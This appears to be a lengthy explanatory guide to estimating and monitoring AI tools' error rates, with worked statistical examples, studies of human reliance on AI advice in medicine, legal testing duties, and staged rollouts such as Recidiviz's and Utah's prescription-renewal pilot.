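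Some methods estimate a tool's accuracy on new cases without knowing the answers. Suppose that in the backtest a tool was right on 95% of cases when it was confident and 70% when it was not. If it is confident on 80% of new cases, its estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. This works only if the tool is as accurate at each confidence level on the new cases as it was in the backtest. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) says that confidence can stop tracking accuracy after a shift. Agreement between models is no more reliable, because it can increase even when their answers are consistently wrong.

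Better software can't fully solve this. Suppose a new clause appears in a firm's contracts, and the courts haven't yet decided whether it is lawful. The tool's error rate depends on how they rule, and reading another million contracts wouldn't reveal it, because the contracts and the tool's answers would be the same either way. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for tools that return a set of plausible answers. Without limits on how new cases may differ from old ones, past cases with known answers and unlimited new cases without them can't in general determine how large those sets need to be to stay reliable for every category.

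Estimates from unlabelled cases can still work if the organisation has good reason to think that only the mix of cases has changed. Otherwise, people have to work out the correct answers for some new cases. This need not take long, because by the earlier calculation, if the tool makes no errors on 59 randomly chosen recent cases, that is enough to show that its error rate is below 5%.

### Comments written with AI

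Public comments are changing quickly because many people now write them with AI. In July 2026, GAO reported that AI-generated comments were making it harder for the IRS to identify duplicates. Its main example is the comments on an August 2023 proposal on digital asset transactions. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that people had "spammed" the agency with AI-written submissions. GAO counted 44,821 comments posted online, while the IRS put the number of letters at more than 125,000, according to the National Law Review.

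A December 2023 proposal on clean hydrogen also drew a mass response, with 29,989 comments posted. Interest groups gave their members templates. Software can group near-identical letters so that staff read one and count the rest. But IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person, even when they all make the same point. The IRS also cannot tell which comments people wrote with AI.

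Suppose an agency tested its tool on comments from 2019, including 10,000 copies of one campaign letter. Deduplication software would have reduced the copies to a single text, so the tool had to read the campaign's argument only once. If 10,000 people now use AI to make the same argument in different words, the tool has to recognise it each time. If it misunderstands the argument, it could make thousands of related errors. But it might do better than before, because AI-written comments tend to be clear and grammatical. The 2019 test can't show whether the tool will do better or worse on the new comments.

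AI-written comments may differ from past comments in content as well as wording. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on US regulations from 2016 to 2026 and asked language models to give feedback on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of the models' feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models' feedback was also more general than the real comments, with fewer citations and less personal experience. The models had no person's views to start from, so the result is weaker evidence about people who ask a chatbot to tidy up their own story. But if many people ask a chatbot for "a comment opposing this rule", the agency may get thousands of general objections, and the rare specific one that could change the rule will be harder to find.

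AI-generated comments seem to be much more common in some settings than in others. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post written by an AI model, reports that detection software classed 91% of 144 comments in two telecoms proceedings as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. Those proceedings mainly attracted companies and trade groups. In Southern California, an AI platform may have helped generate 20,000 emails to an air quality board that narrowly voted against phasing out gas appliances, according to Planning Magazine. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) notes that it is unclear exactly how the campaign used AI. In Britain, a senior caseworker for the Labour Party said that half of the emails the party receives involve AI, according to Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary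 of the British newspaper's report.

A large number of comments doesn't show that people used AI. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) describes two recent US proposals, on research grants and the census, that each drew more than 100,000 comments although earlier versions had attracted few. Marcum and Paine attribute the increase to how drastic the new proposals were.

To adapt its old test, an agency could take 200 past comments with known themes, have several language models rewrite each one in different styles, and compare the tool's errors on the originals and the rewrites. Someone has to check that each rewrite still makes the same argument. The agency could also hide a few unusual arguments among thousands of AI-written variations on a common one and count how many the tool finds. Neither test covers arguments that only an AI would make, so staff should also code a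 random sample of the latest real comments by hand.

### Using the newest cases

The newest cases are the most like future ones, and an AI tool is least likely to have memorised their answers. But there are few of them, and some have no settled answer.

An organisation can therefore use older cases to estimate error rates for each type of case, and the newest cases to check whether those rates still hold. Suppose the law firm expects a 6% error rate after reweighting and tests the tool on 100 contracts from the past three months. Six or seven errors would fit the prediction. Twelve or more would occur only about one time in 60 if the true rate were 6%, so if the firm finds that many, it should look for something that reweighting missed or for signs that the tool had memorised older contracts.

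The lack of settled answers matters much less for some tasks than for others. Staff can read last week's documents and record within days whether a contract has a renewal date or a comment mentions cost, which gives the organisation reference answers. For these tasks, it should test mainly on recent cases and pay for the extra reading. If the answer depends on a later event, such as the exposure of a fraud, the organisation has to rely on older cases, so the test can't show how the tool handles the latest schemes.

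## Deciding whether the measured error rate is good enough

An error rate of 5% is good if an organisation's own staff are wrong on 8% of the same cases, and bad if they are wrong on 2%. Most organisations don't know their staff's error rate, so they should measure it in the same backtest. The organisation has to give staff and the tool the same cases and information, and score both against the same reference answers.

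### Comparing the tool with people on the same cases

Those answers should not come from the people the tool is being compared with. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google tool on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, where two people normally read each one. Some of the researchers work for Google. The study counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, even if nobody had noticed anything on the mammogram. By that standard, the tool found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%. The tool gave false alarms for 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the reader. If the study had counted only cancers found by screening at the time, the two readers together would by definition have found about 100% of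 them, and no tool could have found more.

Because both sides judge the same cases, a paired test suits the comparison. Suppose a tool and a firm's lawyers each classify 1,000 old contracts:

| | Lawyers right | Lawyers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 900 | 50 |
| Tool wrong | 30 | 20 |

The tool's error rate is 5% and the lawyers' is 7%. McNemar's test compares them using only the 80 contracts that one got right and the other got wrong. It leaves out the other 920 because both were right or both were wrong on those. If the tool and the lawyers were equally accurate, the 80 should split about evenly, but the tool was right on 50 and the lawyers on 30. The test statistic is (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5, which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

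A firm might accept a slightly worse tool if it is much cheaper. A non-inferiority test checks whether the tool could be worse than people by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the tool alone is wrong on 45 contracts and the lawyers alone are wrong on 40. The tool's error rate is 0.5 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.3 points lower to 2.3 points higher. The tool passes if the margin is three points but fails if it is two. Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small enough test will find none even if the tool is far worse.

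Kelly and colleagues set a margin of five points for both recall and false alarms, and the tool passed on both. This margin was generous for false alarms, since a tool could have passed with nearly twice as many as the first reader. In a companion study with the same margin, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) suggest that future studies consider separate margins for the two kinds of error.

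### Weighing misses against false alarms

Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are positive. The tool misses 5% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, while people miss 10% and wrongly flag 4%.

| | Tool | People |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 980 | 392 |
| All errors | 990 (9.9%) | 412 (4.1%) |

People have a lower overall error rate than the tool, which misses ten fewer comments but raises 588 more false alarms. The tool is better only if one miss does more harm than about 59 false alarms (588 / 10). If an agency's staff need two minutes to dismiss each false alarm, they spend almost 20 more hours to catch ten more comments, or about two hours per comment. That time is well spent on a legal objection that could overturn a rule, but not on a routine remark about cost.

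The break-even figure also depends on prevalence. With 100 true positives instead of 200, it rises to about 119. In the mammogram study, the tool raised only about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer it found.

If the tool gives each case a score, the organisation can compare it with people more easily by choosing a cutoff at which the tool raises as many false alarms as they do. Whichever finds more true positives is then better, and nobody has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

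The people who deal with a tool's false alarms may view the time this takes differently from the managers who buy the tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used a tool for detecting brain bleeds, and 34% agreed that the extra time spent on its false alarms outweighed its benefits. An organisation should ask the people who deal with false alarms before it decides how much weight to give each type of error.

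### Repeated and scattered mistakes

A tool can have the same error rate as human reviewers but pose a different risk. Suppose a tool and a team of lawyers each misread 30 of 1,000 contracts. The lawyers' mistakes are scattered across many clauses and suppliers. The tool's mistakes are all in contracts from one supplier, whose unusual renewal clause it misreads every time. If that supplier's share of the firm's contracts grows from 3% to 20%, the tool's error rate will rise to 20%, while the lawyers' may hardly change.

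A second check also helps less when it repeats the first one's mistakes. If two lawyers each miss 10% of problems independently, only 1% of problems will get past both, but a second run of the same tool will tend to miss the same problems as the first. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors by copies of the same model on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.68. By the design effect formula given earlier, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

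The problem grows if many organisations buy the same tool. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with setting out this concern, known as algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of loan applications to several banks. An applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects has less to gain from trying another if both rely on similar models, so the same people can be harmed repeatedly.

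Repeated mistakes are at least easier to fix. One new line in the instructions might correct all 30 contracts, whereas no single instruction would correct the lawyers' slips. People's mistakes can also share a cause, since colleagues who trained together may have the same misunderstanding. An organisation should therefore read both the tool's errors and the people's, and count how many have the same cause.

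### Finding groups of cases with more errors

Before the test, the organisation should list the groups of cases where errors might be concentrated, such as particular document types, suppliers, languages or scanning equipment. Within each group, it then compares the tool's misses with people's, and does the same for false alarms. Reading the errors may suggest further groups, but any pattern found this way needs checking on new cases. In 20 independent comparisons where no real difference exists, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level.

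Kelly and colleagues found one clear difference, between two models of X-ray machine from the same manufacturer. The tool would have called back 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from the newer model, compared with 6.3% for the older one. The smaller group had 4,692 women, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Their result for women of mixed ethnicity shows how little can be learned from a small group. The group had 1,132 women but only 21 cancers, and the tool failed the non-inferiority test there although its recall was lower than the first reader's by the equivalent of one cancer. The researchers estimate that measuring recall to within five percentage points requires a group with 150 to 200 cancers found by screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms.

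A small group of cases can thus expose a large problem but can't rule one out. A tool that makes no errors on 20 cases could still have a true error rate of 14%. An uncertain result deserves more attention if it has a plausible cause. When the tool replaced one of the two readers in the study by Warren and colleagues, recall for images from Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower than with two people. Those images included only 35 cancers, so the true gap could be from zero to 14 points. But the tool may have done worse because Siemens images made up only 0.9% of its training data, although Siemens supplies 16% of the screening programme's machines. A hospital with Siemens machines should test the tool on more of its own images before relying on it.

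The organisation should also count the cases that the tool can't process. In the same study these were 8.7% of the total, mostly cases of women with implants or a non-standard number of images. Two people would still have to read each of these cases.

### The error rate of a person using the tool

In most offices a person will see the tool's answer and make the final decision. On a yes/no task, the error rate of the two together is:

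(tool's error rate × share of wrong answers that the person accepts) + (tool's accuracy × share of right answers that the person overrides)

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time, and its user accepts 70% of the wrong answers and overrides 3% of the right ones. The combined error rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 6.4%, which is worse than the tool alone. Because right answers far outnumber wrong ones, overriding even a small share of them can add more errors than the user's corrections remove. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%.

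The tool's advantage in the mammogram study largely disappeared in this way. British screening centres send disputed mammograms, and in some centres every proposed callback, to further readers for a final decision. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers make those decisions for 45,602 women, once where the tool had been the second reader and once where both initial readers had been people. The final decisions caught 49.2% of cancers with the tool and 48.0% without it. The readers overruled 2,307 of the tool's 3,124 false alarms, but they also overruled 93 of its correct flags, mostly for cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. They often had good reason, because the tool had marked the wrong part of the image in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. The tool did not lead to earlier detection, but it reduced total reading time by an estimated 40%.

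Recent experiments vary widely in how often doctors took good advice and resisted bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The physicians switched to the model's answer 64% of the time when only the model was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when only they were right.

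Among physicians who had the right answer when the model was wrong, only 35% (8 of 23) kept their answer if they thought at least one source supported the model's, compared with 92% (23 of 25) if they thought none did. The study's counts also imply that the model alone was right about 87% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports another dermatology experiment, in which professionals were much less willing to change their answers. They took correct advice in only about 10% of the cases where it would have helped, and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 85% of the time. Misleading advice still lowered their accuracy from 51% to 44%.

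Training people to use AI doesn't fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given sound suggestions averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 percentage points, twice the drop in the average.

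Half of the advice in that trial was wrong, far more than a tool that had passed a backtest would get wrong. People might trust a more reliable tool more and check it less. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI system. When later suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

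People may also be better at catching one kind of error than the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, AI tools for detecting brain bleeds raised 293 false alarms and missed 45 bleeds. Radiologists who could see the tools' results raised four false alarms and missed 12 bleeds. No radiologists in the study worked without AI, so it can't show whether the tools helped. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch misses as reliably as false alarms.

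An organisation can measure the combined error rate by running the randomised anchoring test described earlier on old cases and scoring the staff's decisions against a blind reference. The sample should include some cases that the tool got wrong in the backtest, but not so many that staff become unusually suspicious of the tool.

### The parallel run

The next step is a parallel run, which can show whether the backtest result holds for current cases. The organisation uses the same version, instructions and cutoff as in the backtest, and feeds the tool live cases through the systems it will use later. Afterwards, an expert who doesn't know which answer came from the tool decides the cases where the tool and staff disagreed, and checks a random sample of those where they agreed.

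Kelly and colleagues monitored an AI tool on 9,266 mammograms at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. Cancer outcomes would take years to learn, so they tracked how many women the tool would have called back. They had set two limits. The tool's callback rate should exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, and the number of cases needing a further decision should stay below 2.5 times the number with human readers alone. They reviewed the figures after about two weeks and reset the tool's cutoff.

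| Share of women called back | Tool | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original cutoff | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 2, original cutoff | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 1, new cutoff | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, new cutoff | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The tool could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods. But the researchers had chosen the original cutoff using mammograms from around 2016, and the machines and the readers' habits had changed since. Even with the new cutoff, the rate at the second service was more than five points above the first reader's, so by the researchers' limit the tool wasn't ready for live use there.

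The run included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether the tool missed more than people did. An organisation should therefore base the length of a parallel run on the number of true positives it needs rather than on a fixed period. If collecting that many would take years, a shorter run can still reveal technical faults and excess false alarms, as silent trials in hospitals have done.

The organisation should write down in advance what will stop the run. Suppose the backtest gave an error rate of 5%, and the parallel run will cover 300 cases. If the rate still holds, 25 or more errors would occur only about 1% of the time, so 25 is a reasonable limit. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, the run has about an 85% chance of reaching that limit. Three other findings should also stop it, whatever the total:

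- a single error that would have caused serious, irreversible harm and that the existing checks would not have caught
- a group of similar cases that the tool keeps getting wrong
- files that the tool silently skips or reads only in part

After stopping, staff can fix the fault and start again rather than reject the tool, but they shouldn't count the cases they used to find the fault. Once the tool has passed, a small trial in which some staff see its output can show how they respond to it.

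### Legal duties to test before use

In the United States, federal agencies must test some AI tools before use under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-21. The duty covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, among other things. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems. For high-impact AI, an agency must:

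- run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes
- assess the tool's expected benefits against its existing process
- have someone in the agency who didn't work on the tool review that assessment
- keep monitoring the tool after launch

If an agency can't inspect the model, it can query the tool directly or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying the tool directly is safer, because sending the data to the vendor reveals the test cases.

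Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance, and they must stop using high-impact tools that don't comply. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive requirements for a particular tool, but has to give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

The memorandum was still in force in late 2026, but many tools fall outside its testing duty. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are not high-impact. The office reasons that a tool's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and the logic. An agency could make the same argument about a tool that sorts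 public comments. The independence of such reviews is worth checking, because many physicians in the experiments above gave up right answers after seeing wrong ones. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, although waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy.

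Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires the company that provides a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires the company to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. AI that helps courts or arbitrators decide disputes is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and many diagnostic tools count as high-risk because they are medical devices. Ordinary tools for contract review, audit or sorting public comments are not on the list.

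These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. Neither the Act nor M-25-21 sets a maximum error rate, so even where a test is compulsory, someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

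## Checking samples of the tool's work in live use

A tool that has passed its backtest and parallel run can still get worse after launch if the cases change or the vendor updates the model. Complaints will reveal some of the resulting mistakes, but they can't give an error rate because many people never learn that a tool misread their file. An organisation needs regular spot checks to estimate that rate. Audit firms, as described above, have mostly retested their tools only when the tools changed.

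### Drawing and judging the sample

A spot check can follow the same four steps each week:

1. A program picks cases at random from everything the tool processed, including the cases it rejected or left unflagged.
2. A reviewer decides each case from the original file, without seeing the tool's answer.
3. A colleague compares the two answers and records the date, the model version and the severity of any error. If the answers differ, another person decides which is right, without knowing which came from the tool.
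4. The organisation compares the results with limits that it set before launch, and acts if they exceed them.

Checking only flagged cases would measure precision but not how many cases the tool misses, so lawyers use an elusion test, which samples the documents the tool rejected. The limits should come with a specific response, such as returning to full human review until someone finds the cause. Without one, staff who have come to depend on the tool may explain away a month of poor results.

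The precision of the measured error rate depends more on the number of cases checked than on their share of the total. A 5% sample of 20,000 cases is 1,000 cases, which gives a fairly precise error rate, but a 5% sample of 200 is only ten. Checking a sample often takes a modest amount of time. Officials who used the Department for Transport's consultation tool took an average of 160 minutes to review its list of themes against 100 responses. At that speed, 50 responses a week would take about 80 minutes, although checking each response's themes is a different job and could take longer.

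The department makes a formal check of theme assignments optional in live use, partly because its tool did well when researchers corrected its answers. That seems too relaxed, because the F1 score in the blind test ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and each new consultation has new questions.

### Random and targeted checks

Reviewers find more errors if they concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose a tool has several models vote on each of 10,000 cases a month, and the models disagree on 1,000. Staff have time to check 300, so they randomly choose 200 of the disagreements and 100 of the rest.

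| | All cases | Checked | Errors found | Cases each check stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Models agreed | 9,000 | 100 | 2 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 32 | | 330 |

The staff found errors in 10.7% of the cases they checked, but the estimated error rate for the month is 330 / 10,000, or 3.3%. As in the earlier examples of weighting, the staff can make this estimate only because they know each case's chance of selection. If they had spent all 300 checks on disagreements, they would have found about 45 errors and learned nothing about the other 9,000 cases, which contain more than half of the errors.

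A purely random sample of 300 would contain only about ten errors, but it would give a slightly better estimate of the rate, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 6.0%. In the mixed sample, the estimate for the 9,000 cases is based on two errors, so the overall rate could be from about 2% to 8%. It makes sense to keep a random sample for measuring the rate and to use any remaining time to check doubtful cases, mainly to find and correct mistakes.

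Targeting also needs a signal that separates doubtful cases from safe ones. The Department for Transport's models gave probabilities close to 100% even to answers that reviewers thought were wrong. According to the department, the tool restricts the model to a word such as "True", and the probability measures how likely the model is to produce that word after that prompt, not how likely the answer is to be right. Choosing cases by these probabilities would have been little better than choosing at random. Disagreement between models is a more promising signal, but an organisation should check in its backtest that errors are more common where the models disagree.

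### Combining the backtest with live results

Suppose a tool made six errors on 200 past cases and has since made nine errors on 150 randomly chosen live cases. The live cases are better evidence of its current error rate, but there are few of them. Ignoring the past cases would waste information, but combining the two sets directly would give a case from three years ago the same weight as one from last week.

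A compromise is to count each past case as a fraction of a live one. Statisticians call this a power prior. With a beta-binomial model, the formula is:

estimated error rate = (1 + w × past errors + live errors) / (2 + w × past cases + live cases)

Here w is the weight of a past case. The 1 and the 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any testing. It has the same effect as adding one wrong case and one right one. With a weight of a quarter, the estimate is:

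(1 + 1.5 + 9) / (2 + 50 + 150) = 11.5 / 202 = 5.7%

The model also gives a 95% range of about 3% to 9%. The estimate depends on the weight:

| Weight of a past case | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (live cases only) | 6.6% |
| ¼ | 5.7% |
| ½ | 5.2% |
| 1 (same as a live case) | 4.5% |

The right weight depends on how much the error rate tends to change between the test and live use. It is about v / (v + s²), where v is the variance of the backtest result due to chance and s is the typical size of a change in the true rate. Here v is 0.03 × 0.97 / 200 = 0.000146, so the weight should be about a quarter if the true rate typically moves by about two percentage points, or about 0.6 if it moves by one. An organisation that has scored its archive year by year, as described earlier, can use those results to estimate s.

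It should choose how much weight to give the backtest before it sees the live results, so that it can't pick the weight that gives the answer it wants. The weight should be close to zero if the vendor has replaced the model or there are signs that the old one had memorised the test cases. It should also be cut if the live results differ from the backtest by more than chance would explain. In this example, a gap as wide as that between 3% and 6% would occur by chance about one time in six, so there is no strong reason to discard the backtest.

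The choice soon stops mattering. After 1,500 live cases with 90 errors, the estimate is between 5.7% and 6.1% whatever the weight.

### How quickly a check notices a change

Suppose a tool's error rate has been 3%, and staff check 50 random cases a week. They should find an average of 1.5 errors a week. If the rate doubles to 6%, the average should rise to three, but weeks with three errors are also common at the old rate.

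A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects such changes by adding up small excesses over several weeks. Engineers have used these charts to monitor production since the 1950s. A simple version works like this:

1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Each week, add the number of errors found and subtract 2, which is roughly halfway between the 1.5 expected at the old rate and the 3 expected at the new one.
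3. If the score is below 0, reset it to 0.
4. If it reaches 5, investigate.

If staff find 1, 3, 4, 2 and 4 errors in five successive weeks, the score goes 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, and the fifth week triggers an investigation even though no week looks alarming on its own.

The binomial distribution gives the average time each rule takes to raise an alarm:

| Rule | False alarm while the rate is still 3% | Alarm after the rate rises to 6% |
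|---|---|---|
| Five or more errors in one week | 59 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| Six or more errors in one week | 267 weeks | 12.9 weeks |
| CUSUM score of 5 | 105 weeks | 5.4 weeks |

The CUSUM detects the change as fast as the five-error rule but raises a false alarm only about once in two years. Even so, if the tool handles 1,000 cases a week, it will make about 160 extra errors before the alarm. Checking 100 cases a week, with the rule adjusted to match, would roughly halve the delay. The same chart detects large changes much sooner, taking less than two weeks on average if the error rate jumps to 12%.

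These times start when the reviewers give their verdicts. If the correct answer takes two months to arrive, as it may for a diagnosis, the delay is two months longer. Only the random sample should go into the chart, because a week of targeted checks would set off a false alarm.

### Using a second AI to check the first

Having a second AI system judge every output costs much less than having people judge a sample, but the AI judge also makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-checked sample to correct the error rate estimated from the AI judge's verdicts.

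Suppose an AI judge reviews all 10,000 of a tool's outputs and marks 4% of them wrong. People then check a random 300:

| | People say wrong | People say right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge says wrong | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| AI judge says right | 5 | 277 | 282 |
| Total | 21 | 279 | 300 |

In this sample, people found 21 errors and the judge found 18, so the judge's rate is too low by 3 / 300, or one percentage point. Adding this to the judge's 4% error rate for all outputs gives a corrected estimate of 5%. The human results alone would give 7%. The judge marked 6% of the sample wrong but only 4% of all outputs, which suggests the sample happened to contain unusually many bad cases. The method allows for this. The margin of error is about ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.9 for the human results alone. To get the same precision without the judge, people would have to check about twice as many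 cases.

The gain depends on the judge's verdicts matching people's most of the time. With a poor judge, the correction is so uncertain that the result can be less precise than the human sample alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight. The people must also choose their cases at random and decide them without seeing the judge's verdict.

Using an AI judge without a human sample is much riskier, because the judge may share the tool's mistakes, especially if both use the same model. Suppose a new law changes the correct answer for 3% of contracts, and both systems keep applying the old one. The tool's true error rate rises from 5% to about 8%, while the judge's estimate stays at 4%. A human sample would reveal the difference, provided the reviewers know the new law.

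### Recidiviz's staged release

Recidiviz, a US nonprofit, makes software for prisons and for probation and parole officers. One of its AI tools transcribes and summarises officers' meetings with the people they supervise. A summary that wrongly records drug use could affect someone's liberty. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes how Recidiviz releases this tool in four phases.

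| Phase | Testers in the field | Weekly limit | Outputs that people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 meetings | All, within two business days |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 meetings | All, while an AI judge reviews them in parallel |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 meetings | 10%, including every flagged output |
| 4 | Up to 20 | None | A random sample large enough for statistics, while the AI judge reviews everything |

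The entry for the final sample is a paraphrase of "statistically meaningful", which doesn't specify a size. Reviewers grade an output "bad" if it could lead to the wrong official response, "partial" if it has significant errors without that risk, and "good" if it is broadly accurate. The tool moves to the next phase only if the shares of bad and partial outputs are below set limits, which get stricter each time. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase, even after full release.

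The weekly limits are a sensible addition to spot checks because they cap the number of people a fault can affect before anyone notices it. Reviewers also keep reading some of the outputs that the AI judge rated good, to find problems the judge missed.

The third phase shows why it matters how outputs are selected for checking. Ten per cent of 200 meetings is 20. If the AI judge flags 12 outputs, only eight checks are left for the other 188, so each check represents more than 23 meetings. Even if ten weeks of these checks found no errors, that would be only 80 checks, and the true error rate among unflagged outputs could still be almost 4%.

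Inagaki dismisses claims such as "98% error free" because they can only come from test data and are not useful for judging real-world impact. The objection to counting all errors equally is sound. But Recidiviz does not publish its own limits or error rates in this account, so outsiders can judge the scheme's design but not the tool's performance.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has tried a similar approach with a tool that makes medical decisions. In January 2026 it launched a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

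The earlier evidence came from a comparison with physicians on 500 urgent-care video visits. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reports that the system's treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. A bigger weakness is that the study tested a different task. Treating a new complaint in urgent care has little in common with deciding whether someone who has taken a blood pressure drug for years needs a laboratory test before the next refill.

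The state therefore relied mainly on checks in live use. It has since approved other pilots in which AI diagnoses and treats a few simple conditions, such as mild acne. Their terms, given in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, are stricter.

| | Doctronic's original agreement | Pilots for diagnosis and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a prescription goes out | A physician, for the first 250 patients | Two independent physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
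| Condition for moving on | Named measures, without pass marks | At least 95% agreement, and no case missed that the rules reserve for a person |
| Next stage | Physicians review every decision for 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians review cases weekly, afterwards |
| Long-term sample | 5–10% of renewals a month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

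The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the state has to approve the move. This is an improvement, since 250 renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence of how well the tool handles heart drugs. Even so, a tool with a true harmful-error rate of about 1.2% could complete 250 renewals without a harmful error.

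The state published results for the first five months in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

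A higher figure of 97% also circulates, but it counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second physician looked only at cases that the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the score. Under a 95% pass mark like the one for the newer pilots, Doctronic would fail on the lower figure and pass on the higher one, so whoever sets a pass mark has to specify how to count agreement.

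The physicians who supplied these figures worked for Doctronic, knew what the system had recommended and relied on the information it had gathered. Each of these could have inflated the rate of agreement. On the other hand, a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have done harm. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, describes the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild. It also reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun.

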